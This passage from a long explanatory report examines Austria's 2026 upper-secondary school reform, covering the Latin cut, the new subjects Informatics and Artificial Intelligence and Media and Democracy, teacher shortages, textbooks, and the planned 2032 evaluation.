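- Gymnasium pupils who started in class 5 would have had only eight hours, but probably would not have needed the waiver. The additional examination is for graduates of schools without compulsory Latin, and at the Gymnasium Latin is compulsory. The court also treats a suitable Matura certificate as an alternative to the ten hours.
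- Realgymnasium pupils who chose Latin in class 5 have the strongest reason to count their hours, because Latin is only one of two options at their schools. Eight would have been too few for the waiver. However, the January reports mentioned a smaller cut for this type, so it might never have come to that.

The university requirement was therefore a weaker objection to the January plan than the written Matura. It would still have been strange for the ministry to call ten hours the absolute minimum in one decree and make eight the norm in another. The July draft has ten hours, so the two decrees are consistent again, except at a school that goes down to nine.

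### The rectors' proposal

The universities may soon make much of this irrelevant. In October 2026 their association, uniko (2026), proposed abolishing the Latin requirement for law, for human, dental and veterinary medicine, and for all teaching degrees except Latin. About 50 programmes now require Latin, and more than 30 would drop the requirement, according to News.at's *Rektoren wollen Latein-Pflicht in den meisten Fächern abschaffen* (2026).

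The programmes that would keep their Latin requirement include history, philosophy, art history and German philology. Catholic theologians would still need Latin, but Protestant ones would not. Only seven programmes, including classical philology and ancient history, require Latin before students can begin, and all except Egyptology would continue to do so.

The proposal is partly a response to a change in teacher training. Since October the bachelor's degree for secondary teachers has taken three years instead of four and included more teaching practice, so the rectors wanted to reduce the demands on students. Their president, Brigitte Hütter, added that more and more students take the Latin examination as one of their last before graduating. She argued that if they can complete nearly the whole degree first, they can evidently master the material without Latin. It is reasonable to infer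 that they can pass their courses without it, but harder to tell from the timing of the examination whether they would have understood more with it.

The rectors sent their proposal to Wiederkehr because, as education minister, he is responsible for the entrance decree as well as the school curriculum. If he accepts it, the ten-hour waiver will matter to far fewer pupils. A 14-year-old at a Realgymnasium who hopes to become a doctor or a lawyer will no longer have a formal reason to choose Latin over French, and school committees looking for three hours will have one less reason to spare Latin.

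## What the two new subjects are to teach

The July draft contains curricula for both new subjects, in more detail than Austrian teachers are used to. Stockinger told the press agency APA that the old curricula were only frameworks, and called the wording of the new ones "really demanding and not self-explanatory", according to APA's report on News.at. In August the Kinder- und Jugendanwaltschaften Österreichs' *Stellungnahme der Kinder- und Jugendanwaltschaften zur Verordnung des Bundesministers für Bildung* (2026) passed on a similar complaint from the Vienna office's youth advisory board. In a theme that runs through all subjects, pupils are to strengthen their "positive mindset", a phrase the board wanted the ministry to explain or replace.

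When the ministry presented the draft, it described the new subjects by their aims and did not go through them class by class.

### Informatics and Artificial Intelligence

The ministry's press release of 14 July, APA-OTS's *Wiederkehr/Pröll* (2026), describes a subject that connects AI with basic knowledge, an understanding of data, reflection, social responsibility and practical use. Wiederkehr wanted pupils to use AI applications and also to understand how they work, what their limits are, and how they affect society, democracy and jobs.

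Others named similar topics. The children's rights offices thought it very important for pupils to understand how AI systems work, and equally important for them to learn about human-machine interaction, privacy and security. A speaker in the Federal Council listed the handling of AI, data security, control over one's own data and online dangers (Bundesrat, 2026).

None of these descriptions mentions algorithms or programming. The draft very probably includes both, since an informatics curriculum without them would be very odd, especially when pupils have already done some programming in Digitale Grundbildung. But the government has mainly publicized the parts about judging AI and using it responsibly, and its statements don't make clear how much time pupils will spend building anything.

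On 7 July an opposition deputy told the National Council that school informatics had never been real informatics. The deputy said it was more or less a course in using word processors, and that the government was now renaming it, probably for the third time (Nationalrat (2026), transcript). The criticism is unfair to the schools that teach informatics well, and it ignores the extra hour. But the deputy has a point about the name, because the subject will only be new if pupils do things in class that they did not do before.

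### Why AI has no unit of its own

In the bill's impact assessment, the Bundesministerium für Bildung wrote that AI would be a fixed part of the new informatics subject's central concepts, not an isolated extra topic.

"Central concepts" seems to have a specific meaning in this reform. The geography draft, *AHS-Oberstufe 4. Lehrplanentwurf* (2026), has a section called "central subject concepts", which gives teaching a common structure from class 5 to class 8. If informatics follows the same pattern, its concepts will be things like data, algorithms and networks, and AI will come up under several of them. Pupils learning about data would see that a program can learn from examples, and that bad examples produce a bad program. Pupils learning about algorithms would study procedures that adjust a set of numbers until the errors become small.

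A separate unit on AI would have to repeat much of the course, because nobody can explain machine learning without data and algorithms. A unit on the chatbots of 2026 would also be out of date by September 2030, when the first pupils under the new curriculum reach class 8. The principle that a model can only be as good as its examples will still be true then.

Spreading AI over the whole course makes it hard to tell how much of it anyone is teaching. Wiederkehr told deputies in July that the extra hour was meant to make room for AI (Nationalrat, transcript), which would mean about 35 lessons over the whole upper level. A parent or school inspector could check whether those lessons took place if AI had its own unit, but when it is spread out, a teacher who feels unsure about machine learning can get by with a few remarks in each chapter.

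### The unnamed international framework

The ministry also wrote in the assessment that the content follows "an international framework", but did not name the framework there or in the July press release. Two documents are plausible candidates.

The ministry was describing the content of informatics as a whole, and the Informatics Reference Framework for School, which the European coalition Informatics for All published in 2022, covers the entire subject. Its eleven core topics include human-computer interaction, and privacy, safety and security, which are two of the points that the children's rights offices picked out when they commented on the draft. The obvious guess is the draft framework for AI literacy in primary and secondary schools that the OECD and the European Commission published in 2025, but it covers only AI.

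The 2022 framework is therefore somewhat more likely, but this is an inference from a few matching words. The ministry could settle the matter in the final decree. That would be useful to teachers, because a course based on an AI literacy framework would probably spend more time on using and judging AI, and one based on an informatics framework more on algorithms, programming and how computers work.

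### A lesson on learning from examples

Wiederkehr wants pupils to understand how AI applications work and where their limits lie. This aim is easy to agree with and rather vague. The following lesson, which is not from the draft, illustrates what it could mean in class 5.

The class wants to build a filter for junk messages. A traditional programmer would write a rule, such as "block every message with more than three links". In machine learning, the computer works out the rule from examples that people have labelled. The teacher hands out six messages, and the pupils count the links and the words in capital letters in each.

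| Message | Links | Words in capitals | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 5 | junk |
| B | 5 | 3 | junk |
| C | 3 | 4 | junk |
| D | 0 | 1 | wanted |
| E | 1 | 0 | wanted |
| F | 2 | 2 | wanted |

Training this filter only involves calculating averages. The average junk message has 4 links and 4 words in capitals, and the average wanted message has 1 of each. The filter gives a new message the label of whichever average is nearer.

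Suppose a message arrives with 2 links and 4 words in capitals. Its squared distance is (2 − 4)² + (4 − 4)² = 4 from the junk average and (2 − 1)² + (4 − 1)² = 10 from the wanted average. The junk average is nearer, so the filter blocks the message. Pupils who draw this on squared paper will find that the filter reduces to a single line, and a message is junk if its links and words in capitals add up to more than 5. This rule, which nobody wrote, classifies all six messages correctly.

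The teacher then tests the filter on four new messages. The filter classified every training example correctly, but it gets only two of these right. It blocks the school newsletter, which has 6 links and 1 word in capitals, and lets through a politely worded fraudulent message with no links and 2 words in capitals.

The pupils can try to repair the filter by adding two newsletters to the training examples, each with 6 links and 1 word in capitals, and labelling them as wanted. The average wanted message now has 3 links and 1 word in capitals. This moves the dividing line, so a message now counts as junk if its links plus three times its words in capitals come to more than 11. The newsletter scores 9, so it gets through.

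However, a junk message with 7 links and 1 word in capitals also gets through. It scores 10, and the old filter would have blocked it. The polite fraud still gets through because it has about as many links and words in capitals as an ordinary message. More examples of the same kind would not help much, so the pupils would need to count something else.

A lesson like this shows why the ministry might want AI inside the core concepts. The pupils have worked with data and an algorithm, and they can program the filter in a few lines or build it in a spreadsheet. They can also discuss whose private messages the class may use for training, and whether it is worse to lose a newsletter or to receive a scam. A large language model, the kind behind a chatbot, also adjusts numbers to fit examples, but it has billions of them instead of four, and it predicts the next piece of text instead of choosing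 between two labels.

### The Krems curriculum for adults

Schools will have a second document to draw on, the AI basic curriculum (KI-Basiscurriculum) from the University for Continuing Education Krems. The university wrote it for the OeAD, Austria's agency for education and internationalisation, as part of a national programme for digital skills. Grundschober, Maurer and Nestawal collected more than 200 learning outcomes from existing frameworks and condensed them into seven learning fields (*KI-Basiscurriculum*, final report, 2025).

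| Learning field | What learners do |
|---|---|
| 1. Recognise and understand AI | Tell AI apart from rule-based software that does not learn, try out applications, judge which uses are realistic and desirable |
| 2. Handle AI responsibly | Examine data protection, fairness, transparency and discrimination |
| 3. Judge AI-assisted information searches | Check results for gaps, distortions and invented facts |
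| 4. Communicate and cooperate with AI | Work with others where AI is involved, and protect their digital identity |
| 5. Create with generative AI | Make texts, images, audio or video, and assess quality and authorship |
| 6. Shape processes and make decisions with AI | Compare options with the help of AI while people keep control |
| 7. Learn, live and maintain relationships with and despite AI | Decide how far to use AI for learning and in their relationships |

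Each field has three levels, ranging from simple tasks with direct guidance to independent work. The authors tested an earlier version on four professors, in conversations of 35 to 50 minutes each, and then made several changes. For instance, they included AI and society in all seven fields instead of making it a separate one. The ministry made much the same choice about AI in informatics.

Grundschober and colleagues wrote for adult education and vocational training, especially for people without a technical background. The ministry nevertheless praised the curriculum in July for teaching AI skills in an age-appropriate way. It also argued that AI education is needed because 70 percent of people in Austria rate their knowledge of AI as low, while 39 percent already use generative AI (APA-OTS). Those figures cover the general population, so they are a good reason for a curriculum for adults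 but little evidence about 15-year-olds who have just finished four years of Digitale Grundbildung.

Some of the Krems material would still work well in an AHS classroom. In one ten-minute exercise, learners put the same prompt to several language models and compare the answers, which shows them that a confident answer can be wrong. They also practise cross-checking and reverse searches. They are meant to distinguish machine learning from generative AI and from hybrid systems, and to think about "cognitive offloading", the loss of a skill through leaving it to a machine.

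But none of the Krems curriculum's seven short goals includes programming or training a model. A school that relied on it too heavily would have a good course for users of AI. That is close to what the opposition deputy complained about, except that students would learn to use chatbots instead of word processors. The ministry gives the curriculum only a supporting role in the new subject, which seems right.

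### Bloem's objection

Roderick Bloem, a professor of computer science at Graz University of Technology, thinks the reform is far too small. He chairs Informatik Austria, an association for university computer science. In a June interview with the newspaper Kurier (Beganovic 2026, *Neues Schulfach für KI*), he welcomed the reform as a step into the 21st century after a long backlog. But he said that shaping the digital world takes a lot of practice, and that nobody learns it "in three years with one weekly hour each".

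Bloem wants informatics to be compulsory in every type of school, from primary school to the Matura, or at least throughout the AHS. He also wants it to be a Matura subject in its own right. His main reason is that if Europeans only consume technology, they will have to import all of it and remain dependent on others. He pointed out that China had announced AI teaching for all school years.

He complains about both the gaps between the years and the total amount of time. The gaps are small. By his account, pupils have Digitale Grundbildung in all four lower-level classes and informatics in three of the four upper-level classes, so one more weekly hour would be enough to give them a compulsory digital subject every year until the Matura.

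The total number of lessons is a bigger problem. Three weekly hours come to about 105 lessons, compared with 350 for Latin even after the cut. With one lesson a week, a class halfway through a program has to wait a week to continue, and longer if there is a public holiday. Two lessons a week in all four years would be eight weekly hours, five more than in the draft. Those five would take more time from other subjects than the January plan took from Latin, and that plan was dropped by the end of spring.

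It is also debatable whether every pupil needs that much. Europe's dependence on imported technology is an argument for training more specialists, who could take informatics as an elective. Bloem's better argument for a compulsory subject is that technological knowledge should not be left to a small, privileged group. Electives mostly attract pupils who are already interested, often because someone at home is.

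Twelve days after the interview, Wiederkehr presented the extra hour to the National Council. This was the closest the government came to an answer, though he was not replying to Bloem, who considers that increase insufficient. The government does not seem to have responded publicly to the demand about the Matura. It could meet that demand without making informatics compulsory until the end of school, since Latin is a Matura subject even though most pupils never take it.

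Calls for more informatics predate this government. Informatik-Austria's letter *Ausbau des Informatik-Unterrichts in der AHS Oberstufe, Entwurf vom Sommer 2023* (2023), signed by university rectors, deans and heads of institutes, went to Martin Polaschek, Wiederkehr's predecessor, in October 2023. It was about a draft from that summer for expanding informatics in the AHS upper level. So the ministry had been working on the idea for years before anyone connected it with Latin.

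### Media and Democracy

Wiederkehr has often based his case for the reform as much on media as on computers. Beganovic recalled that he said in a January Instagram video about AI that it was becoming harder and harder to tell true from false. That concern supports teaching AI, but it supports the second new subject even more strongly.

Media and Democracy combines media education and civic education. Wiederkehr said it would equip young people to put information in context, understand different perspectives and take an active part in democratic society. News.at reported that the subject is to include both theory and practical projects. In the Federal Council, a supporter of the law justified it by citing disinformation, manipulated videos and AI-generated content that people can hardly distinguish from the real thing (Bundesrat (2026), transcript).

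The Kinder- und Jugendanwaltschaften Österreichs approved of the combination because young people need to understand how media, public opinion and democratic decisions affect one another. They also wanted pupils to use media to take part in politics. But they wanted all children to receive media education during compulsory schooling and before they turn 14, since not every family prepares them for social media.

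The projects could be the most valuable part. In another example that is not from the draft, a class might start with a manipulated video of a local mayor. Pupils would look for the original recording, find out who spread the fake and why, and compare how a newspaper and a few popular accounts handled it. They could then publish a correction and see how many people it reached compared with the fake. They would learn something about the mayor's job as well as the video, which is presumably why the ministry wants the two topics taught together.

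The same video could equally be used in informatics, where pupils would learn how a model produces such images. Bloem placed media education in communication studies and described informatics as a technical subject about how to represent the world in data and get new knowledge from it. He saw ethics as the important overlap. The two teachers will agree on who covers what at a well-organised school, but pupils elsewhere may be taught the same material on deepfakes twice.

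The overlap with history is larger. The AHS already has a compulsory subject called "History and Social Studies/Civic Education" in classes 5 to 8, with seven weekly hours, according to politik-lernen.at's *Politische Bildung im Lehrplan der allgemein bildenden höheren Schule (AHS)* (2020). Civic education is also a teaching principle, so teachers of every subject are supposed to contribute to it.

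The new curricula keep and extend that idea, with 13 themes that run through all subjects. The list in the geography draft includes media education, civic and democracy education, and informatics education. News.at reported that the ministry has now written these themes directly into the curriculum of each subject. Pupils will therefore study democracy in history and in Media and Democracy, and the written curricula for all other subjects will also include it.

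The new subject still has a purpose, because when every teacher is responsible for civic education, each can easily assume that a colleague is teaching it. A separate subject has its own teacher, its own mark and about 70 lessons. History has about 245 lessons, but they have to cover several centuries.

The ministry used the opposite reasoning for AI, where it thought a separate unit would be a mistake. The two decisions can be reconciled, because AI is at least part of informatics, which has a specialist teacher and an extra hour, whereas media education had no compulsory subject of its own in the upper level. But if a school merges Media and Democracy with history and adds no hours, media education there will be in roughly the same position as before.

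### An elective in Vienna

The Gymnasium Stubenbastei in central Vienna introduced an elective called "Artificial Intelligence and Digital Humanism" in September 2025, ahead of the reform, according to Ö1's *Künstliche Intelligenz als Pflichtwahlfach* (2026). It is open to pupils in classes 6 and 7. Digital humanism is the view that people should shape technology according to human values instead of adapting themselves to it. The school developed the course as a pilot project with TU Wien, the city's technical university, and the Wienbibliothek, the city's public research library.

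Of the school's partners, the technical university can help teach how the models work, and the library has expertise in sources and how far to trust them. The school's single course covers much of what the reform divides between two subjects. The school introduced it under existing rules and without an argument about Latin.

Not every school can expect the same. The pupils at the Stubenbastei chose the course, and they are a year or two older than the class 5 pupils who will be the first to take the compulsory subject. Most Austrian schools are also not within a short walk of a technical university.

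The reform could even make courses like this one harder to run, because the default timetable cuts an hour of electives, and the Stubenbastei used elective hours to teach AI.

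## Teachers, materials and the start in 2027

The new curriculum will take effect one upper secondary grade at a time, on 1 September of each year from 2027 to 2030, according to News.at.

| School year | New curriculum | Old curriculum |
|---|---|---|
| 2027/28 | Class 5 | Classes 6, 7 and 8 |
| 2028/29 | Classes 5 and 6 | Classes 7 and 8 |
| 2029/30 | Classes 5, 6 and 7 | Class 8 |
| 2030/31 | All classes | None |

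Students who are in class 4 this winter will start class 5 in September 2027 and will be the first to use the new curriculum in each class from then on. They will reach class 8 in September 2030 and take the Matura in early summer 2031, when they will be the first to have completed the whole upper level under the new curriculum. Students one class ahead of them will keep the old curriculum until their Matura in 2030.

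But if he repeats a year, he will join his sister's year and change curriculum halfway through, without having had the new lessons in class 5. This could happen fairly often, because more than a third of pupils do not complete the upper level in the regular time, though some of them leave altogether. Schools will need a way to help these pupils catch up.

The 2027 start is tied to the new lower-level curricula, which began in September 2023. Children who entered class 1 that month will reach class 5 in September 2027. If the ministry postponed the whole reform, they would move from a new curriculum to an old one that does not build on it. The ministry could have postponed only the two new subjects, which it added to a curriculum that had been in preparation for years.

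### What schools need by September

The plan will affect only about 23,000 pupils in its first year, a quarter of the upper level, but schools need to have nearly everything ready for them.

| What schools need | Who provides it | Latest reported position |
|---|---|---|
| Final curriculum decree | Education minister | Still a draft in October 2026 |
| Decision on how to teach Media and Democracy | School community committees | Due by February 2027 |
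| Approved textbooks | Publishers, with the ministry's approval | Extended deadline for submissions, autumn 2026 |
| Training for Media and Democracy | University colleges of teacher education | Running since October 2026 |
| Training in the new curricula for all subjects | University colleges of teacher education | Planned for the summer semester of 2027 |
| Informatics teachers with knowledge of AI | School authorities and colleges | Further training planned |

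In August, schools were expected to choose between a separate subject and a combined one by autumn. By October, the deadline had moved to February. The summer semester only starts around then, so most school committees will still vote before their teachers have had any training in the new curricula.

### Textbooks

Austrian pupils get their schoolbooks free through a state scheme, the Schulbuchaktion, which normally covers only ministry-approved books. Approval usually takes one to two years. When News.at reported in August, the 2027 start was 13 months away, and the public was still commenting on the draft curriculum that the books have to follow.

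The ministry extended the deadline for publishers to submit books until autumn. The publishers' association, Allianz Bildungsmedien Österreich, said several companies were already working hard on the new subjects, but that the books would be ready in time only with "pragmatic special rules" for quality control and approval. Publishers want to sell these books and have no obvious reason to exaggerate the difficulty, so their warning deserves at least as much weight as the union's.

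Textbook authors who started in the summer had to assume that the ministry would not change the draft curriculum much. The more the draft changes in response to the public comments, the more they will have to rewrite. The ministry therefore has a reason to leave the draft alone if it wants the books on time.

A late textbook would matter less for Informatics and Artificial Intelligence, for which the ministry says a wide range of teaching materials already exists. It is commissioning additional materials for Media and Democracy. Schools can also use the ministry's Lernapps platform, which offers learning apps that have passed a quality check.

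### Who will teach informatics and AI

The ministry wants teachers with a degree in teaching informatics to cover the AI content, so it plans shorter further training for them instead of a separate college course.

This is partly reasonable, since a qualified informatics teacher already knows about data and algorithms. But the training has a lot to cover. Wiederkehr told the Nationalrat that the extra hour would make room for algorithms, AI, data security, control over one's own data and the dangers of cyberwar. A teacher who graduated in 2005 may never have trained a neural network and could not have studied a chatbot like today's at university.

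The bigger doubt is whether there are enough such teachers. Bloem, who considers three weekly hours far too few, told Beganovic in a June interview that the main challenge was finding enough well-trained and enthusiastic teachers, which he called "still a difficult problem". He thought the government understood the problem very well but was less clear about the solutions.

Neither the ministry nor the union seems to have given a figure for the shortage during the debate. Nobody outside the ministry can say how serious it is without knowing how many qualified informatics teachers the AHS has, how many informatics lessons other teachers give, and how many new teachers graduate each year.

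The extra informatics lessons would require about 50 full-time teaching posts, or 100 if schools split every class into two groups for the computer room. This estimate assumes that a full-time teacher gives 20 lessons a week. The roughly 23,000 pupils in each grade make about 1,000 classes of 23, so one more weekly hour of informatics per class would add about 1,000 lessons a week across Austria once all four grades have changed over.

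Fifty posts are not many for a whole country, but Digitale Grundbildung, the compulsory digital subject in lower secondary schools, needs the same teachers. On the same assumptions, one lesson a week in every class of the Mittelschule and the AHS lower level comes to about 15,000 lessons a week, or 750 posts. Stockinger, of the AHS teachers' union, says that the subject still has too few trained teachers four years after its introduction, and that schools keep giving it to colleagues who need more teaching hours.

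He fears the same will happen with the new subjects. This could happen because a school with three classes in each grade will need only three more informatics lessons a week, which is too few to advertise a job for. If its informatics teacher is already fully occupied, the head will look for another teacher with three lessons to spare, who may be a geography teacher.

Weiss's proposal in the union's magazine, Gymnasium, to add informatics hours without cutting other subjects would have run into the same problem.

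### A new teaching degree

More informatics teachers are coming, but not by 2027. The University of Vienna and the teacher colleges in Vienna and Lower Austria have a new joint curriculum for future teachers of Digitale Grundbildung and informatics, Verbund Nord-Ost's *Teilcurriculum für die Unterrichtsfächer Digitale Grundbildung und Informatik* (2026). The senate approved it on 29 January 2026.

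All students on this course take 90 credits in the two subjects, plus a teaching placement. Each credit stands for 25 hours of work. Nine of the 90 credits are for programming. In a three-credit course on the foundations of intelligent systems, students learn about neural networks, compare different kinds of machine learning and try out the methods on simple examples. A 15-credit module covers emerging technologies, which in this curriculum include generative AI.

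Three credits are 75 hours, which is little time for the technical foundations of a field that is now in the school subject's name. That should still prepare these students to teach a lesson like the junk-mail filter, and they will be better prepared than most of their older colleagues. They also take eight credits of media education, so they could help with the media part of Media and Democracy.

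Students who began the three-year bachelor's degree this autumn will finish in summer 2029 at the earliest. By then the first pupils under the new curriculum will be about to start class 7, so for the first two years schools will have to rely mainly on their current teachers. They will also compete for the new graduates with every Mittelschule that needs someone to teach Digitale Grundbildung.

### Who will teach Media and Democracy

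No teachers hold a degree in Media and Democracy, because parliament only created the subject in July. The ministry's solution is a part-time course worth 30 credits, the workload of one full-time semester. Five of the 14 university colleges of teacher education were to offer it from autumn, and they may adapt the content to the participants. This flexibility suggests that the ministry expects teachers of several subjects to take the course and has not reserved Media and Democracy for teachers of any one subject.

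Thirty credits are a serious qualification, equal to a third of what the Vienna students do in their two subjects, but they take 750 hours of work. A teacher who started in October 2026 and wanted to finish before September 2027 would have to study about 16 hours a week, including holidays, on top of a job. Many participants will probably start teaching the subject before they finish the course.

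By the same calculation as for informatics, Media and Democracy will need about 2,000 lessons a week, or 100 full-time posts, if every school offers the full two hours. History teachers are the obvious candidates because their subject already includes civic education. At schools that merge the two subjects, they will presumably teach most of the lessons. They know less about how recommendation algorithms choose videos than informatics teachers, who may never have taught how a bill becomes law.

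Language teachers are another possibility, because some of them will have hours to fill. At a Gymnasium with three classes per grade and the default timetable, Latin will eventually lose six lessons a week, more than a quarter of a full-time job. Media and Democracy will gain the same number, so a head could fill the Latin teachers' hours with the new lessons.

In a parliamentary question in May, Brückl asked whether the ministry would retrain language teachers or move them to other subjects, how many, and by what criteria. In its July answer, the Bundesministerium für Bildung gave no number and announced no retraining programme for them. It wrote that schools set their own priorities within the limits of their rooms, the staff the school authority assigns them and those teachers' qualifications. It also promised to monitor the change and said that the colleges would offer a round of further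 training, with a focus on the individual subjects and online courses for heads and teachers.

The mention of qualifications is the most informative part of that answer. A school with four Latin teachers and one informatics teacher may well set its timetable by who is available, whatever its committee thinks of Latin. This favours Latin at schools that set their own timetables, because keeping its hours also keeps its teachers employed. Teachers of other subjects then have to give up lessons, and the ministry has no plan for them either.

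The loss will be gradual because the cut applies only to pupils under the new curriculum. It will not reach its full size until 2030/31, and some teachers will have retired by then. Austrian secondary teachers also normally qualify in two subjects. A Latin teacher whose other subject is history can move to Media and Democracy quite easily, but one who teaches Latin and French could lose lessons in both and would have much more to learn.

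### Whether a year is missing

"We are missing at least a year for serious implementation, if not two," Stockinger said in August. He complained that the colleges did not yet know what to teach the teachers. The ministry said that preparations were under way and that quality-checked materials and properly trained staff would be available from the first year.

Two months later the training had started, as the ministry had promised, but there was still no final curriculum. Stockinger told News.at that the change was "no longer seriously feasible". He was also angry with the ministry over its plan to remove the staff representatives' veto when schools merge their management, and that dispute may explain some of his language. The facts he gave about the timetable mostly match the ministry's.

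The new curricula are more detailed and put more emphasis on applying knowledge, in mathematics and biology as much as in informatics. Stockinger's most important warning was that most schools had not yet noticed they were supposed to teach completely differently from next year, because the argument about media, democracy and AI had drawn attention away from the change.

He is right that most of the work lies in the new curricula, which cover every lesson a class 5 pupil has, whereas the new content accounts for three weekly hours over four years. "Completely differently" is probably too strong, though, since a good mathematics teacher will still teach functions. If the colleges hold the general training between February and summer, teachers will have to plan their first year during the holidays.

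A start in 2027 looks possible. Teachers can begin with photocopies and an incomplete course, as they have with other reforms, and only one grade has to change in the first year. But the union has the better argument about quality. The ministry normally needed one to two years to approve a textbook, and it has not explained how it can do this properly in a few months. The first pupils will probably get a rougher version of both subjects than those who start in 2029.

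If the final decree lets schools choose which classes take Media and Democracy, they could teach it in classes 6 and 7 and gain a year to train their staff. This would cost nothing, and the minister could easily allow it.

### The AI strategy for schools

Teachers of the new subjects will also have to decide what pupils may do with AI in class. In September the ministry was working on a new AI strategy for all schools to replace one from 2023. It was to cover permitted tools and examination rules, according to News.at's *Wiederkehr will wegen KI Leistungsbeurteilung an Schulen anpassen* (2026).

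The strategy that Wiederkehr presented on 6 November is much looser. News.at's *Wiederkehr präsentierte KI-Strategie für Schulen* (2026) reports that it contains no binding rules and no list of the best applications. Wiederkehr compared it to the North Star, which does not show people where to take the next step. Teachers still make the decisions about AI in lessons and have final responsibility for marks.

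Teachers already have a set of answers to common questions, and from spring 2027 they will be able to ask a contact point to check a particular application. The Lernapps platform is due to offer vetted AI applications from the summer semester. If it does, informatics teachers will have a few months to try them out before the new subject begins, though they may not have textbooks that early.

Wiederkehr wants pupils to learn first without AI, then about AI, and only then with it. The subject Informatics and Artificial Intelligence suits the second step well, but it comes late. Wiederkehr said in September that the large majority of young people use AI before they are 14, often for delicate personal questions, and he wants Digitale Grundbildung to deal with AI use earlier. A class 5 teacher will mostly be explaining a tool that pupils have used for years and correcting their habits.

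Marking is still unsettled. Wiederkehr thinks AI has made homework less important, and that testing, arguing and presenting in the classroom matter more. But in subjects with formal written class tests, such as mathematics, current rules bar teachers from setting additional checks, like having pupils redo a homework problem in class. The minister agrees with Stockinger's earlier criticism of this restriction and wants to change the decree on assessment, but says he must first discuss it more widely and with his coalition partners.

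The present assessment rules might work for the two new subjects. Formal class tests are used mainly in German, mathematics and languages, so teachers of Media and Democracy should be free to mark presentations and discussions. Projects that pupils finish at home are harder to mark fairly, and practical projects are supposed to be a large part of the subject's appeal.

### The evaluation in 2032

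The ministry plans an internal evaluation of the new curricula in 2032, a year after the first Matura under them. According to the Kinder- und Jugendanwaltschaften Österreichs' comment on the draft, the evaluation is to consist of a structured survey through the online school evaluation tool IQES and an analysis of conversations with heads and school quality managers, the officials who supervise schools.

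These methods can show whether schools introduced the subjects, how they fitted them in and what went wrong, but they are much less suitable for finding out whether pupils learned anything. For example, a head can report that Media and Democracy has a good teacher and a full classroom, but not whether the pupils have become better at recognising a manipulated video.

The children's rights offices objected that the plan does not expressly include pupils. They want the ministry to commit to asking a representative group of pupils about the new subjects, their chances to take part in decisions, and the differences between schools. They also could not tell whether young people had helped develop the draft. Pupils have a vote in the school community committees, but the offices would like simpler ways for pupils other than the elected representatives to be heard.

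The ministry should accept this modest request. Pupils are the only people who sit in all the lessons, so they would notice if two subjects repeated each other. The ministry should also ask them before 2032. By then the first year group will have left school, and they will be much easier to reach in class 8 than at university or at work.

The staged start would allow a better evaluation, because the ministry could compare pupils taught under the old and new curricula. Pupils who take the Matura in 2030 will be the last under the old curriculum, and the 2031 group will be the first under the new one. The ministry could give both groups the same short test on AI and media in class 8. The comparison would be imperfect because other things will change between the two years, including AI itself. The test would have to be ready by spring 2030, since an evaluation that begins in 2032 will come too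 late to test the older group at school.

The offices' other main criticism was that the reform extends media education only at the AHS. Better training for those who already teach Digitale Grundbildung would reach children in every lower secondary class without adding a subject. It would also require far fewer new teachers than a separate weekly lesson for each class, which would take about 15,000 lessons a week, over seven times as many as Media and Democracy.

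The offices also insisted on regular training for the themes that run through every subject, especially sexuality, bullying and discrimination. Their youth advisory board asked how much individual teachers could be expected to do to use pupils' different first languages in lessons, another goal of the draft. Both add to the demands on the same colleges and teachers in the same summer semester.

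## What is lost when Latin is reduced

At schools that use the default timetable, a pupil who takes Latin will have about 70 fewer Latin lessons over four years. Opponents of the cut say that pupils will not learn to read Latin properly and will know less about Europe's past. They also say that pupils will reason less well, write worse German and find AI harder to understand.

Latin lessons teach the language and its texts directly. If they also improve students' reasoning or German, that is transfer, where learning one thing improves performance in another. Psychologists have been testing such claims about Latin for about a century, so this part of the argument can be judged on research evidence.

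Most of the objections date from early 2026, when Wiederkehr still wanted to cut Latin from 12 weekly hours to 8. Some are much weaker against a default of 10 hours.

### How much Latin pupils will read

The simplest objection is that eight lessons instead of twelve are "definitely not sufficient for a serious acquisition of the subject". It comes from a petition that circulated in February, quoted here in the English version from FIEC, the international federation of classicists' associations (*Petition against the reduction in the number of hours*, 2026). The petitioners offer no evidence and do not say what would count as serious.

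The heads of classics at the universities of Vienna, Salzburg, Graz and Innsbruck had already sent the minister their own protest on 31 January. In *Offener Brief an BM Wiederkehr zum „Plan Z“*, Büttner, Anglmayer-Geelhaar and colleagues (2026) opposed any cut to Latin but did not claim that eight hours would be too few to learn it.

The petitioners are probably right about eight hours, at least for pupils who start Latin in class 5. A Latin course begins with grammar and vocabulary, and pupils mostly read original authors later. Suppose a teacher needs 200 lessons for the foundations, though some classes will need more and others fewer.

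| Weekly hours over four years | Lessons in total | Lessons left for reading |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 420 | 220 |
| 10 | 350 | 150 |
| 8 | 280 | 80 |

On these figures, the July draft removes a sixth of the lessons but almost a third of the reading. The January plan would have removed nearly two thirds of the reading. Teachers could protect the reading by rushing the grammar, but then pupils would understand less of what they read.

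Pupils who start in class 3 are much better off. They have already had 280 lessons when they enter the upper level, and under the July draft they would still have 430 lessons for reading, compared with 500 now.

Few pupils learn to read Latin fluently even without a cut. Vereeck, Janse and colleagues (2023), in *Why Plato needs psychology*, point out that pupils of classical languages memorise large amounts of vocabulary and many forms and rules, but hear no natural conversation. They see too little text for reading to become automatic. If pupils already read too little, a cut that falls mainly on reading worsens the subject's weakest point, though a defender of the reform could conclude that two fewer hours do little damage because pupils still work out each sentence slowly after twelve.

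### Literature, history and power

The petitioners believe that understanding thousands of years of intellectual history helps form mature, independent-minded citizens. They also complain that literature in general has been losing ground in Austrian schools for years to "supposedly competence-oriented text types". The second complaint has little to do with AI, and keeping twelve hours of Latin would not resolve it.

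The FPÖ's education spokesman, Brückl (2026), makes a similar case in his motion of 25 February, *Kein Sparen beim Fremdsprachenunterricht*. He argues that ancient texts provide standards of language, argument and political thought that have shaped how Europeans see themselves. Büttner and colleagues argue more specifically that for centuries the defenders of very different forms of government justified them mostly in Latin, so pupils who examine these justifications critically come to understand democracy better.

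The Donation of Constantine, a forgery the professors do not mention, illustrates what they could have in mind. Medieval popes used this decree, in which the emperor supposedly gave them authority over the western Roman Empire, to support their claims to worldly power. In 1440 the humanist Lorenzo Valla showed that it was fake, partly by pointing to Latin words that nobody would have used in that way in Constantine's time. A class that reads a page of Valla learns about power, propaganda and how to check a source, which is a good part of what Wiederkehr wants from Media and Democracy. A history teacher could tell the story in German in twenty minutes, but pupils without Latin could not check the evidence themselves.

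The best argument for Latin is that pupils get to know the texts they read, a benefit that does not depend on transfer to other subjects or skills. If they read fewer Latin texts, they lose some of that knowledge. Even uniko, the university rectors' conference, which wants to drop Latin as a requirement for most degrees, says it should remain part of education for broad cultural understanding.

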